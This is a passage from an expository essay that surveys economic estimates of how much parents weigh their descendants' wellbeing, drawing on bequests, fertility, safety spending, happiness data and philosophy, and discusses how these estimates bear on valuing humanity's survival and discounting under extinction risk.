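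Insurance choices help distinguish saving for care from saving for heirs, which look the same in a bank account. *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks* (Lockwood, 2018) studied single American retirees. A year in a private nursing-home room cost about $84,000 in 2010, and more than half of 50-year-olds will spend time in a nursing home. Someone who saved only to cover this bill should want insurance against it, so they could spend more of their savings. Yet only about 10% of people over 65 had long-term care insurance, and about 5% of retirees bought annuities.

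Lockwood found that a model without bequest motives could explain either how much retirees save or how little insurance they buy, but not both. If its retirees worried enough about care to save as much as real retirees do, they would also buy far more insurance, and if they worried little enough to buy so little insurance, they would save far less. With a bequest motive added, the model could explain both. Retirees who want to leave money lose less by holding a large reserve, since their heirs get whatever they don't need for care.

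People also go without insurance because insurers pay out only about 82 cents per dollar of premium and reject some applicants, and because Medicaid, a public programme, pays for care once people have little money left. Lockwood included the high prices and Medicaid in the model and still needed a bequest motive, especially to explain why rich retirees, who are less likely to rely on Medicaid, rarely buy insurance. A parent who wants care from a daughter might instead avoid insurance for strategic reasons.

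In Lockwood's estimates, bequests are a luxury good, meaning people leave a larger share of their wealth as they get richer. Warm glow can produce this pattern, but altruism predicts it too. A parent with an α of 0.44, a σ of 2 and a child on $50,000 gives nothing until their own income passes $75,000, then gives a growing share of it. Rich people could therefore leave most of the money without caring more about their children than poor people do. Retirees' saving and insurance choices can show that they value leaving an estate, but contain no information about how their heirs are doing, so we can't use them to tell warm glow from altruism.

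De Nardi and colleagues extended this kind of model to couples. When one spouse died, the household's wealth fell by $160,000 on average, mostly because money went to heirs other than the surviving spouse. Couples who cared only about each other would have had no reason to leave money to other heirs. The model implied that 53% of households saved more for medical costs than for bequests, but richer households and couples, who held most of the wealth, saved more for bequests. De Nardi and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the version they published in 2025. They also estimated that 44% of all the money passed on at death was given voluntarily.

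Their simulations show why a figure like 44% should be interpreted cautiously. Removing bequest motives from the model reduced total wealth by 14.8%, and removing medical costs reduced it by 3.1%. Removing both reduced it by 42.5%, far more than the two effects combined. A retiree with $200,000 in savings can use the same money for a nursing home if they need one and for their children if they don't. Removing one reason to save leaves the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the savings between the two.

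*Why Do Households Save and Work?* (Borella, De Nardi and colleagues, 2025), which follows people from age 26, found larger separate effects. Removing bequest motives from the model reduced total wealth by 23.8%, and removing medical costs reduced it by 13.1%, partly because people in the model could change their plans decades before retirement. Earlier estimates of the share of wealth due to bequests ranged from 20% to 80%, and Borella and colleagues think many were too high. Bequest motives seem to matter for total saving in all of this recent work, but their measured size depends a good deal on which years of life and which other risks the model includes.

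### What people do with more freedom in their wills

In many countries the law reserves part of an estate for close relatives, so a will reflects the law as well as the wishes of the person who wrote it. Switzerland relaxed its rules in January 2023, cutting the share reserved for children by a third and abolishing the share reserved for the dead person's parents. On average, the share of an estate that people could leave to anyone they liked rose from 39% to 58%.

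Brülhart and Soler (2026), in *Unfree Wills*, compared 16,887 wills that people drafted anonymously on a Swiss website before and after the 2023 cut in the minimum share of an estate that parents must leave their children. For unmarried parents, the minimum fell from 75% to 50%, and the average share they left their children fell from about 86% to about 69%. Brülhart and Soler calculate that the old rules had forced 52% of people with children to leave them more than they wanted to. Estimates of altruism based on Swiss bequests before 2023 would therefore partly reflect inheritance law.

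The new minimum also seems to have influenced people whom the old one had not constrained. The number leaving their children more than the old minimum fell, but it should have stayed the same if the change had affected only people who wanted to leave less than the old law required. People apparently treat the legal share as a guide to what is proper. If so, even a freely chosen bequest is not a pure measure of how much they care.

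Most of the money that parents took from their children's shares went to spouses and unmarried partners. Brülhart and Soler estimate that, across everyone in the study, about a third of each newly free share went outside the core family, to charities and to a group that included friends and more distant relatives such as cousins. That estimate depends on the comparison group, which includes people whom the reform affected only slightly, along with some whom it did not affect at all. When they used only the unaffected people, their main method gave a gain of 0.3 percentage points for friends and distant relatives, too small to distinguish from zero, although they did detect an effect with an alternative statistical model.

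The people who used the website may not be typical either. Someone happy with the default division has little reason to write a will, and the charities that pay for the site appear on its list of suggested heirs. Brülhart and Soler also could not see how large the estates were or whether people later copied out and signed the documents, as Swiss law requires.

The increase for friends and distant relatives came mainly from people who had no children and whose parents were still alive. It is therefore little evidence of whether parents care for other families' descendants as well as their own, and in any case a bequest to a friend benefits someone who is already alive. Swedish records from 2001 to 2005, which cover nearly all estates, suggest that people with close family rarely use their wills to help other families' descendants. They left only 1% to other relatives, friends and charities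 combined. In a British experiment, strong encouragement from legal advisers raised the share of callers' wills that left something to charity from 11.8% to 16.5%. All of that increase came from people without children.

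## Estimates of the parameter from economic models

To estimate the altruism parameter from observed bequests or gifts, an economist has to account for incomes, taxes, lifespans and everything else that affects saving. Calibration accounts for these together in a simulated economy whose households work, save, have children and die much as real ones do. The economist gives all the parents the same altruism parameter and calculates how much they would leave to their heirs. If the simulated bequests are too small, the economist raises the parameter and runs the simulation again. The published estimate is the value at which the simulation matches the real economy.

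The model assumes that parents are altruistic, so a good match to the data doesn't show that they are. If people save for a reason the economist left out, the calibration may attribute that saving to altruism and make the parameter too high.

### Matching national wealth

*Measuring Time Preference and Parental Altruism* (Nishiyama 2000) jointly estimates how much people discount their own future and how much they care about their children. Both affect saving, so total wealth alone can't separate them. A country of patient people who ignore their heirs could hold as much wealth as a country of impatient people devoted to theirs, but the second country would leave larger bequests. Nishiyama therefore matched the model to two US figures, the ratio of capital to yearly output and the size of bequests.

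The simulated households start adult life at 30 and die at either 75 or 90. They don't know which, so some of their bequests are accidental. Parents and children react to each other, since a child who expects a large inheritance saves less, and a parent with a rich child leaves less. With a curvature of 2, the simulation matched the data when people gave wellbeing about 6.6% less weight for each year of delay, and parents gave each child household's wellbeing 0.51 times the weight of their own at the same date. Parents had 1.35 child households on average, so the combined weight on their children was 0.69 times the weight on themselves.

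This model left out gifts, so Nishiyama counted half of real gifts to children and grandchildren as bequests. A few months later, Nishiyama (2000) added gifts in *Bequests, Inter Vivos Transfers, and Wealth Distribution*, and then needed two different weights to match the data. Parents valued their children's future wellbeing about 20% less than their own when deciding on bequests, and their children's current wellbeing more than 50% less when deciding on gifts. If parents have a single level of concern for their children, at least one of these numbers must reflect something else. Nishiyama suggests that parents hold back gifts to young adults to avoid discouraging them from working, which would make the gift weight too low. The bequest weight would be too high if retirees were really keeping the money for medical costs.

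Curvature matters even more than the choice between gifts and bequests. Laitner (2014), in *Wealth Accumulation in the US*, matched American private wealth in 1995 under four different assumptions about it:

| Elasticity of marginal utility | Same-date weight needed | Yearly time factor needed | Simulated estate-tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.02 | $21.6 billion |
| 2 | 0.15 | 1.00 | $21.0 billion |
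| 1 | 0.41 | 0.98 | $19.0 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.97 | $14.5 billion |

All four versions produce the same total wealth, though the highest weight on descendants is eleven times the lowest. Parents in the model don't know how much their later descendants will earn. With high curvature, a descendant's poverty counts as especially bad, so rich parents save large estates as insurance even if they put little weight on each descendant. With low curvature, parents save as much only if they put a high weight on each descendant.

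Laitner chose between the versions by comparing the estate tax revenue each produced with a target of $18.7 billion. Higher curvature raises more tax because it concentrates bequests among the very rich, who pay higher rates. A curvature of 1, with its weight of 0.41, came closest to the target. But the version with a weight of 0.15 missed by only $2.3 billion, and the target depends on Laitner's estimate that tax planning hides about 42% of taxable estates. Without that adjustment, the target would have been $42.9 billion. A curvature of 1 is also at the low end of the range economists usually use in such simulations, about 1 to 5. The estimate of 0.41 is therefore much less certain than the fit to total wealth suggests.

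In every version of the model, people's saving for their own later years accounted for 84% of private wealth. The altruism parameter accounted for the remaining 16%, so a modest error in how the model treats retirement could substantially change the estimate of that parameter.

### Matching family size

Parents also show concern for children by having them. Gary Becker and Robert Barro built a model of this choice, which they set out in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility* (1986). It adds the number of children per parent, n, to the dynastic utility function:

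U(t) = u(c(t)) + βn^(1−ε)U(t+1)

Here β is the weight parents place on an only child's lifetime wellbeing, and the exponent ε describes how their concern for each child changes with family size. If ε is 0, a second child does not reduce their concern for the first, so two children count for twice as much as one. If ε is 1, parents divide a fixed amount of concern among their children, so two together count for no more than one. Parents in the model keep having children until the benefit they see in another equals the cost of raising it, so more altruistic parents have larger families.

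Cordoba (2015), in *Children, Dynastic Altruism and the Wealth of Nations*, calibrated this model and applied it to 116 countries. According to Eden, Cordoba started from the cost of raising a child and calculated the weight that would make parents stop at the number of children they actually have. This gave a same-date weight of 0.11.

Suppose raising another child costs $400,000, and the child's life would be worth $4 million to the child. A parent who finds the extra child only just worthwhile places a weight of 0.1 on the child's welfare. If the child's life were worth $2 million, the weight would be 0.2. Economists observe the cost but have to derive the value of a life from the model's utility function, so an estimate of altruism may be low only because the model assigns a high value to life. The calculation also assumes that people have as many children as they choose, although infertility,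 accidents and the lack of a partner all affect family size.

Cordoba set ε at 0.288, which gives each of two children about 82% of the weight an only child would get, so the two together count 1.64 times as much as an only child. The figure comes from a 2004 survey in which Mark Dickie and Victoria Messman asked parents what they would pay to relieve a child's symptoms during a short respiratory illness. For each 1% increase in the number of children in the family, parents were willing to pay about 0.29% less per child.

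This may not be a good measure of how parents divide their concern. Parents of four usually have less money to spare for each illness than parents of one, and could offer less even if they cared about each child equally. In 2010 Joshua Angrist, Victor Lavy and Analia Schlosser studied natural experiments, in which chance events changed the size of a family, and found no evidence that parents invest less in each child when they have more children. Eden reads this as support for an ε of 0. Mohamad Adhami and colleagues used household spending to produce a third estimate, about 0.2. The disagreement matters most for growing or shrinking populations, because ε drops out of the formula when each person has one child on average (n = 1).

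In *The Elasticity of Intergenerational Substitution, Parental Altruism, and Fertility Choice*, Córdoba and Ripoll (2018) later found that the standard model can greatly overvalue a child's life. With the curvature that economists usually assume, the model implies that an extra child is worth many times what parents spend on the child, and that people should have much larger families than they do. Córdoba and Ripoll changed the method by giving trades between parent and child a separate parameter.

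They then estimated the new parameter from family size, so the estimate of altruism came mainly from how much parents spend on their children. A typical American family with two children and a low or middle income spends about 10.8% of its lifetime income on goods for each child. Matching the model to this figure gave a weight of 0.307 on the child's lifetime wellbeing. In the calibrated model, young parents consume about one and a half times as much as each child. Some of that difference may be because small children need less food and space than adults, in which case 0.307 is too low.

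Parents in the model give their adult children nothing. Córdoba and Ripoll consider this a fair description of an average American family, in which gifts and bequests are small. Their estimate and Nishiyama's are therefore based on almost entirely different things that parents do for their children.

### Matching parents' happiness to their children's

All of these estimates use money as a proxy for wellbeing. *What Can Happiness Research Tell Us About Altruism?* (Schwarze and Winkelmann, 2005) instead uses people's own ratings of their lives. Participants in a long-running German survey rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and children stay in the survey after they leave home. Schwarze and Winkelmann matched 2,106 parents with their adult children in the data from 2000 to 2002 and estimated how much happier a parent is when a child is one point happier.

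The estimate before any adjustment was 0.25 points. Some of this arises because prosperous parents tend to have prosperous children, and controlling for the parents' income, health, work and other circumstances reduced the estimate to 0.17. Cheerful parents may also have cheerful children. Following the same parents from year to year, which removes the effect of lasting traits like this, reduced it to 0.06.

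The remaining link could run from parent to child, so Schwarze and Winkelmann used only the part of a child's happiness predicted by the child's own circumstances, such as health, work and income. The estimate fell to 0.02, which they could not distinguish from zero. They prefer 0.06 because the two estimates did not differ significantly, but they acknowledge that the statistical test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

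Even 0.06 isn't trivial compared with other influences on happiness. When a child became 1.5 points happier, the parent's happiness rose about as much as it would from a 20% rise in household income. The published version of the study, *Happiness and altruism within the extended family* (Schwarze and Winkelmann, 2011), used two more years of data and estimated the equivalent rise in income at 20% to 45%, depending on the method.

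The happiness data also have weaknesses as a measure of altruism. Parents don't always know how their grown children are feeling, which pushes the estimate towards zero. A parent might also give up a great deal for a child and feel no happier. Better data would not easily fix this second problem, because the weight that parents give to their children's welfare when making choices may differ from the weight it has in their own happiness.

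An average can also hide large differences between parents. Schwarze and Winkelmann point out that if only a fifth of parents were altruistic, an average weight of 0.06 would mean a weight of 0.30 among that fifth. *Happiness functions with preference interdependence and heterogeneity* (Bruhin and Winkelmann, 2009) used the German data to estimate the altruistic and selfish groups separately.

Such differences affect the average weight on later generations. If everyone places a weight of 0.06 on their children, the weight on grandchildren is 0.06 squared, or 0.0036. If a fifth of families place a weight of 0.30 on their children in every generation and the rest place none, the average weight on grandchildren is a fifth of 0.09, or 0.018, which is five times as large.

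### Putting the estimates on one scale

These weights don't all measure the same thing. Cordoba's 0.11 compares parent and child at the same date, whereas Córdoba and Ripoll's 0.307 compares their whole lives and already includes the delay between generations. Cordoba assumes pure time preference of 2% a year and parents who are 25 years older than their children, so the generational weight is:

β = 0.11 × 1.02^(−25) = 0.11 × 0.61 ≈ 0.067

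Spread evenly over 25 years, this is a factor of about 0.90 a year, so descendants' wellbeing loses about 10% of its weight with each year that separates them from the parent. Time preference accounts for only 2 percentage points of this, and limited altruism accounts for the rest.

After four generations, a weight of 0.11 shrinks to about 0.00015 and a weight of 0.51 to about 0.07, before any discount for time. A parent with the higher weight therefore puts more than 450 times as much weight on great-great-grandchildren as a parent with the lower one.

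The combined weight on all later generations, β/(1 − β), differs less because it depends mostly on the nearest generations. If the population is constant, Cordoba's β of 0.067 gives all of a person's descendants together about 7% of the weight of the person's own lifetime wellbeing. Nishiyama's 0.51, with the same 2% time preference, gives a β of 0.31 and a total of about 45%. In a model of spending on AI risk, switching between these estimates would change the value of the future more than sixfold.

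But this comparison combines Nishiyama's altruism with Cordoba's patience, and Nishiyama estimated much stronger time preference. In Nishiyama's model children are 30 years younger than their parents, and a yearly factor of 0.934 compounds to about 0.13 over 30 years. Multiplying that by Nishiyama's altruism estimate of 0.51 gives the next generation a weight, β, of about 0.066. This is almost the same as Cordoba's β, although their estimates of parental altruism differ almost fivefold.

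That agreement is partly luck, since the models have little in common, but it still shows why a weight shouldn't be separated from the time preference estimated alongside it. Laitner's results show this too. The four versions have same-date weights from 0.06 to 0.67, but multiplying each by its own time factor over the 26 years between generations narrows the range to roughly 0.10 to 0.30, because a version with less altruism needs more patience to fit the data.

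The last two columns of this table use each study's own time preference and assume a constant population:

| Study | Data | Method | Published weight and its unit | β | All descendants, relative to oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishiyama, without gifts | US capital and bequests | Calibrated model of saving | 0.51 on each child household, same date | 0.07 | 7% |
| Nishiyama, with gifts | US capital, bequests and gifts | Calibrated model of saving | About 0.8 for bequests and under 0.5 for gifts, on children's wellbeing | No single value | No single value |
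| Laitner | US wealth and estate tax, 1995 | Calibrated model of saving | 0.41 on the child, same date | 0.24 | 32% |
| Cordoba | Family size and the cost of children | Calibrated model of fertility | 0.11 on the child, same date | 0.07 | 7% |
| Córdoba and Ripoll | US spending on children, family size and income | Calibrated model of fertility | 0.307 on an only child's lifetime wellbeing | 0.31 | 44% |
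| Schwarze and Winkelmann | German life satisfaction, 2000–2002 | Statistical comparison of the same parents over time | 0.06 points of parent's happiness per point of child's | Not comparable | Not comparable |

Someone who thinks governments should ignore pure time preference would use α on its own. The total for all descendants would then be about 12% of one's own wellbeing with Cordoba's weight, 69% with Laitner's and 104% with Nishiyama's. For Nishiyama's estimate, ignoring pure time preference raises the value of the future about fifteenfold.

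### Whether the motive is altruism

Laitner tested the calibrated model against the concentration of wealth, which it had not been set up to match. In 1995 the richest 1% of American households in the relevant age range held 27.7% of private wealth. The model predicted 21.5%, and a version in which nobody cared about their heirs predicted only 13.3%, which is some evidence that rich people leave money to their heirs on purpose.

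The fact that a model with altruism can reproduce the concentration of wealth isn't strong evidence for altruism, because a model that Jagadeesh Gokhale and colleagues published in 2001 did about as well with accidental bequests alone. In that model the altruism parameter is zero. Laitner replies that rich people go to some trouble to avoid estate tax, which would make little sense if they didn't care what happened to the money. This counts against accidental bequests but not against warm glow, since someone who enjoys leaving a large inheritance also has reason to protect it from tax. Models with warm glow have no altruism parameter, because the simulated parents respond to the size of the bequest and not to how the child is doing.

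One way to separate the two motives is to look at how parents respond to risk. A parent who cares how a child lives should save more when the child's income is uncertain, whereas a parent who only enjoys giving has no reason to. In *Dynastic Precautionary Savings*, Boar (2016) tested this with the same American survey that Altonji and colleagues used. Boar measured how hard it is to predict lifetime earnings at each age and in each occupation, then compared parents whose children faced different amounts of uncertainty. When uncertainty about a child's lifetime income was 10% higher, the parent consumed 0.6% to 0.8% less. Parents of children under 40 spent about $2,600 a year less than they would have if the uncertainty had been resolved.

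Children who can count on their parents' savings might choose riskier careers, which would produce the same pattern. The effect shrank only slightly when Boar accounted for the child's first line of work and left out the self-employed. The effect is better evidence of altruism than a bequest because it shows parents responding to their children's circumstances. It also fits the finding that families don't fully share their incomes, since parents can insure a child against serious misfortune without making up every lost dollar.

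In Boar's simulated economy, parents hold nearly two thirds of their wealth to protect their children from income risk. In Laitner's simulations, altruism accounted for only 16% of private wealth. The two figures cover different groups and counterfactuals, but the gap is wide enough to show how much the share attributed to altruism depends on the risks a model includes. In Boar's model, parents and children also make decisions separately. Children overspend to attract more help, and parents respond by saving less for them. An economist who ignored this would probably underestimate how much parents care about their children, because their lower saving would look like indifference.

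Other recent models of family insurance suggest that part of a bequest may pay for care. In *Save, Spend or Give?*, Barczyk, Fahle and Kredler found that older Americans whose children look after them enter nursing homes later and leave larger bequests, especially of housing. Homeowners also spend their wealth much more slowly than renters, and often sell the house only when they move into a nursing home. A calibration that treats the value of the house as a gift to the heirs, and ignores the care and the parent's wish to stay there, would overestimate altruism.

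Models of parental investment, by contrast, suggest that a calibration that counts only bequests would underestimate altruism, because it leaves out parents' time and their spending on education. In *Intergenerational Altruism and Transfers of Time and Money*, Bolt, French and colleagues used data that follow people from birth to retirement to estimate how both affect children's skills. Both contributed more than gifts of cash to inequality and to its persistence across generations.

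## Why money left to heirs does not price their existence

Even if one of these models had measured exactly how much weight parents give their children's wellbeing, a decision about human survival would also depend on how much wellbeing is at stake, which is very different for a bequest and for an extinction. A parent deciding whether to leave another dollar considers β × u′(c), the weight on the next generation times the wellbeing that dollar would add. The value of the next generation existing is β × u(c), the same weight times all the wellbeing in those lives, compared with no lives at all.

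### The constant that bequests don't reveal

Economists often write the wellbeing a person gets from consumption as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ)

Here θ is the elasticity of marginal utility, and ū is a constant that sets how good it is to be alive. An extra unit of consumption adds c^(−θ) to utility, an amount that doesn't depend on ū. The formula still needs ū, as Jones (2023) explains in *The A.I. Dilemma*, because Jones gives death a value of zero. When θ is above 1, the consumption term is negative, so without ū every life would be worse than death.

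Suppose a parent who earns $100,000 gives $20,000 to a child who earns $20,000. The parent then lives on $80,000 and the child on $40,000. With θ = 2, this gift implies a same-date weight α of 0.25. The table shows what a year of life would be worth to the child, in the child's own money, under four values of ū. Consumption is in units of $40,000.

| ū | Gift | α implied by the gift | Value of a year of the child's life |
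|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20,000 | 0.25 | −$20,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | 0.25 | $40,000 |
| 7 | $20,000 | 0.25 | $240,000 |
| 12 | $20,000 | 0.25 | $440,000 |

When ū is 0.5, the child's life is worse than never existing, but the parent still gives $20,000 because the money makes that life less bad.

Once an economist knows what the child consumes, the choice between the rows depends on ū, not α. With ū at 7, the child's year contains 6 units of wellbeing, which the parent counts as 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. An extra $40,000 is worth 0.25 units to the parent at the margin, so the parent values the child's year at six times $40,000, or $240,000, before subtracting the cost of the gift. The child values the year at the same amount. Parents give until a dollar matters equally to them in either person's hands, so they convert the child's wellbeing into money at the same rate as the child does.

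The constant cancels out of any choice in which the child is alive either way. Examples are saving a tax cut for an heir, dividing an estate between siblings, and putting money aside because a daughter's income is uncertain. Eden's model likewise ranks paths of consumption for a given population, so its altruism weights don't cover whether people exist.

Economic growth can lower the value of leaving money to heirs while raising the value of their existence. A parent has little reason to leave money to heirs who will be ten times as rich as the child in the example. But with ū at 7, a year of those heirs' lives contains 6.9 units of wellbeing, compared with 6 for the child, so the parent has slightly more reason to want them to exist.

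Choices about how long to live do reveal the constant, ū. In the simplest model in Hall and Jones's *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), lifetime wellbeing is life expectancy multiplied by u(c), so a higher ū makes people more willing to give up goods for extra years. They use this to explain why health care's share of American spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. As people get richer, a third car adds little to their wellbeing, but another year of life still adds as much as before.

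Jones sets ū using the value of a statistical life. A value of $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live comes to $250,000 a year, about six times average consumption of $40,000. With θ = 2, this gives ū = 7.

Someone who wants to value descendants' lives could therefore take ū from evidence about risk and the weight from evidence about families. This is a sensible way to fill the gap, but it assumes that never being born is equivalent to dying, because the evidence about risk shows only what living people will pay to avoid death. It also assumes that parents give a child's existence the same weight as a child's extra income. A woman might do anything for the children she has, yet have been content to have none. Adding a fixed bonus or penalty for having a child to her utility function would not change how much she leaves to a living child.

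### Family size and children's safety

Decisions about having children do concern whether someone will exist, but they show only whether the parents thought one more child was worth what they would give up. A couple who stop at two might have valued their first child at millions, but their decision to stop doesn't show that. Models of fertility rely on assumptions for the value of the earlier children.

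No couple decides whether there will be a next generation, because other people will have children whatever that couple does. A couple who choose to have none will still want doctors and bus drivers when they are eighty. They can expect other people's children to do those jobs, but would lose them if births stopped everywhere.

Spending on children's safety is closer to a life-or-death choice. *Altruism, Fertility, and the Value of Children* (Birchenall and Soares, 2007) draws on three studies that inferred the value of adults' and children's lives from safety decisions. The last two columns of the table show how much counting child deaths as well as adult ones adds to the estimated benefit of falling American death rates, using each study's figures.

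| Study | Safety decisions | Value of a child's life | Value of an adult's life | Added benefit for an 18-year-old | Added benefit for the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blomquist, Miller and Levy (1996) | Seat belts, child seats, motorcycle helmets | $4 million | $2 million | 200% | 80% |
| Mount and colleagues (2000) | Choice of family car | $2.62 million | $3.88 million | 128% | 52% |
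| Jenkins, Owens and Wiggins (2001) | Bicycle helmets | $1.3 million | $2 million | 79% | 27% |

The studies differ on whether adults value a child's life more than an adult's. Some of the difference may come from the assumptions needed to turn a purchase into a value of life. The helmet figures are based on the assumptions that half the benefit of a helmet comes from preventing deaths and half from reducing injuries, and that people don't always wear them. In a survey by Mark Dickie and Victoria Ulery, parents would pay more to spare their child an acute illness than to avoid one themselves, but the survey did not directly address the risk of death.

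Birchenall and Soares put these values into a model in which parents care about their own consumption and about the number and wellbeing of their surviving children, and suffer a separate loss if a child dies. Together, the value of an adult's life, the value of a child's life and the point at which parents stop having children determine the size of that loss, the altruism parameter and how parents' concern changes with family size. The altruism parameter comes out between 0.03 and 0.06, below even Cordoba's 0.11.

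They then estimated what Americans alive in 1965 would have paid for the fall in death rates over the next thirty years. Life expectancy rose from 70 to 76, and the share of children who died before age five fell from 2.84% to 0.99%. An 18-year-old would have paid between $16,000 and $20,000 for the fall in adult deaths, and between $13,000 and $40,000 more for the fall in child deaths. The fall in child deaths adds less for the population as a whole because the model assumes that people over 40 no longer have altruistic concern for their offspring.

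In 2007 Birchenall and Soares wrote that including altruism and fertility "easily doubles" the estimated American gain. In the journal version, *Altruism, fertility, and the value of children* (2009), they made this claim only for young adults, and even for them the lowest of the three estimates is less than double.

Very little of the increase comes from concern for distant generations. The 18-year-olds in the model also value lower death rates in every later generation, but with altruism parameters this small, the formula implies that this adds only about 2% to 4% to what an 18-year-old would pay. More than nine tenths of the benefit from fewer child deaths comes from sparing parents the loss of a child.

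Birchenall and Soares value that loss at between $1.2 million and $3.9 million, and the benefit to a parent of having one more child at around $100,000. The gap is partly a result of the method. In their model, as in other fertility models, the value of an additional child stays close to the cost of raising one, and most of what parents pay for safety counts toward the separate loss. Still, court awards show a similar gap. Birchenall and Soares note that damages for the wrongful death of a child can come close to their estimate of the loss, whereas awards for an unwanted birth after contraception fails are low and mostly cover the cost of raising the child.

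This is a problem for anyone who treats an unborn descendant's life like a living person's. Extinction would kill the children alive at the time, and the $3.9 million figure is relevant to them. It would also prevent all later births. Applying $3.9 million to each of those births would count grief for children nobody had known. If we used $100,000 instead, we would be valuing the loss of all births at the amount parents put on one more child when plenty of others exist.

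### Caring about humanity without caring about descendants

People may also want humanity to continue for reasons unrelated to family. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, a 2013 essay based on his book *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will die peacefully after a long life, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days later. He expects most people to find this deeply disturbing and to lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher would see less reason to look for a cure, and a composer might see little point in writing for an audience that would soon be gone.

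Fear for loved ones could explain this reaction, since many of them would die in the collision. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no one has been born for more than 25 years. In this scenario, everyone alive can live out a normal lifespan. Scheffler thinks people would still despair, and concludes that they need strangers to exist in the future in order to find their own lives worthwhile.

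If Scheffler is right, this applies to people without children too. The childless composer has no heirs, so a model based on bequests or family size would show no concern for the future, even if the composer would pay a great deal to prevent extinction. But the thought experiment doesn't completely isolate the motive, because an ageing population with no young workers would also face hunger and failing hospitals, and some of the despair might be about that.

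Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who wrote commentaries for Scheffler's book, object that these reasons are self-regarding, because people would want humanity to survive so that their own lives still have a point. This hardly matters for measuring what people would pay, since cost-benefit analysis counts self-interested wishes. But it might mean that people only need to believe humanity will survive. Scheffler imagines a choice between restoring humanity's future and taking a drug that makes people falsely believe in it, and he expects people to think the drug is worse. If he is right, they would have reason to prevent even a sudden extinction that nobody saw coming.

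Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in *Boston Review*, points out a limit that matters more for valuing the long-run future. Perhaps only imminent extinction would rob people of their sense of purpose. If so, they would have a self-interested reason to want humanity to last a few generations beyond their own deaths, but would need some other motive to care about what happens after that. A cancer researcher's work may depend on there being patients in fifty years, but it is hard to see how it depends on there being any in fifty thousand.

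Johnston also challenges Scheffler's claim that the existence of future strangers matters more to us, in some ways, than our own survival or our loved ones' survival. People couldn't value anything without oxygen or the Big Bang either, but nobody concludes that those matter more to them than their children. Scheffler's scenarios don't make people choose between the two, as a fair comparison would. Johnston suggests asking whether someone would let everyone they know die now so that humanity could last a few generations longer, but admits not knowing how people would answer. This weakens Scheffler's ranking, but people could still value humanity's survival a lot even if they value their families more.

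Johnston also objects that if a worthwhile life required worthwhile lives after it, the last generation's lives would not be worthwhile, so neither would their parents' lives, and so on back to the beginning. Since humanity will end eventually, no life would ever have been worthwhile. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme and thinks we can avoid it by recognising that friendship, music and good food are worth having whatever comes later. Scheffler accepts that people would still enjoy such things in an infertile world, but thinks they would enjoy them less. They disagree about how much of life's value would be left, and imagined scenarios can't settle that.

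Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, gives a reason for wanting humanity to continue that doesn't depend on anyone's projects. Frick rejects the argument that we should prevent extinction because more happy lives would make the world better, and defends the view that, in many cases, adding people with worthwhile lives makes the world neither better nor worse. The formula β × u(c) works much like the argument Frick rejects, because it adds the wellbeing of each person who comes to exist.

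Frick's preferred argument is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Fanciullo, in a later discussion, explains that Frick compares humanity with natural wonders, works of art and cultures. Someone who properly appreciates such a thing will want it to last. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many painfully and too young, and that the key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. Frick's argument would explain why that difference matters even to someone who sees no value in increasing the number of happy lives.

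Frick takes no position on how strong these reasons are, so the argument can't supply a figure for a cost-benefit analysis. The figure would also depend on what counts as humanity. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the meaning of the term, suggests that most people don't use the word just to mean all living humans, and that humanity seems more like a corporate entity, separate from its members. If that entity is what has final value, most of the value might survive a disaster that left a million people alive. A calculation that added up descendants' wellbeing could rate the same disaster nearly as bad as extinction if the population never recovered.

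## Saving and market prices when the future may not arrive

Someone who thought humanity would probably end within thirty years would have little reason to build up an estate for their children, however much they loved them. How much people save for their heirs therefore depends both on how much they care about them and on how likely they think those heirs are to exist.

Bequests alone can't separate pure time preference from a belief that humanity may end. Suppose a parent has a same-date weight α of 0.8 and no pure time preference, but believes that humanity has a 1% chance of ending each year. By that belief, humanity has a 74% chance of surviving a thirty-year generation, so the parent saves as if the generational weight β were about 0.59. A parent with the same α who was sure humanity would survive, but had a pure time preference of 1% a year, would save almost the same amount.

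The difference matters when someone uses β to value the prevention of extinction, because a model of AI risk normally contains its own probability of extinction. If an economist put 0.59 into such a model and also multiplied the next generation's wellbeing by a 74% chance of survival, the weight would fall to about 0.44, because the 0.59 already includes the first parent's fear of extinction. HM Treasury lists its allowance for catastrophe separately from pure time preference, but the two can't be separated by looking at a bequest alone.

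### How extinction risk enters the discount rate

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) builds a model that isolates the effect of survival. The people in it have no pure time preference, so they discount future consumption only because there may be nobody left to enjoy it. Each year humanity has a constant probability M of going extinct. If it survives, each person has a constant probability m of dying from some other cause, whatever their age.

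A selfish person values next year's consumption only if they live to enjoy it, which has probability (1 − m)(1 − M). For small risks, this amounts to discounting the future at about m + M a year. Such a person doesn't care whether they die alone or with everyone else.

In a dynasty, people value the consumption of every family member equally, including those born later. With a birth rate of b, the family's size changes by a factor of (1 + b)(1 − m) each year while humanity survives. The weight on next year's consumption becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b), and the discount rate is about m + M − b. If births balance deaths, m and b cancel out and only M remains, because having children protects a family's future against the death of any one member but not against the death of everyone.

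For example, suppose m is 2% and the perceived extinction risk rises from 0.1% to 1% a year:

| | Discount rate, M = 0.1% | Discount rate, M = 1% | Weight on consumption in 50 years, M = 0.1% | Weight on consumption in 50 years, M = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 2.1% | 3.0% | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Dynasty of constant size | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Both discount rates rise by about 0.9 percentage points, which multiplies the dynasty's rate by ten but increases the selfish person's by less than half. If the extra danger had been to individuals, and births had risen to replace those who died, the dynasty's discount rate would not have changed.

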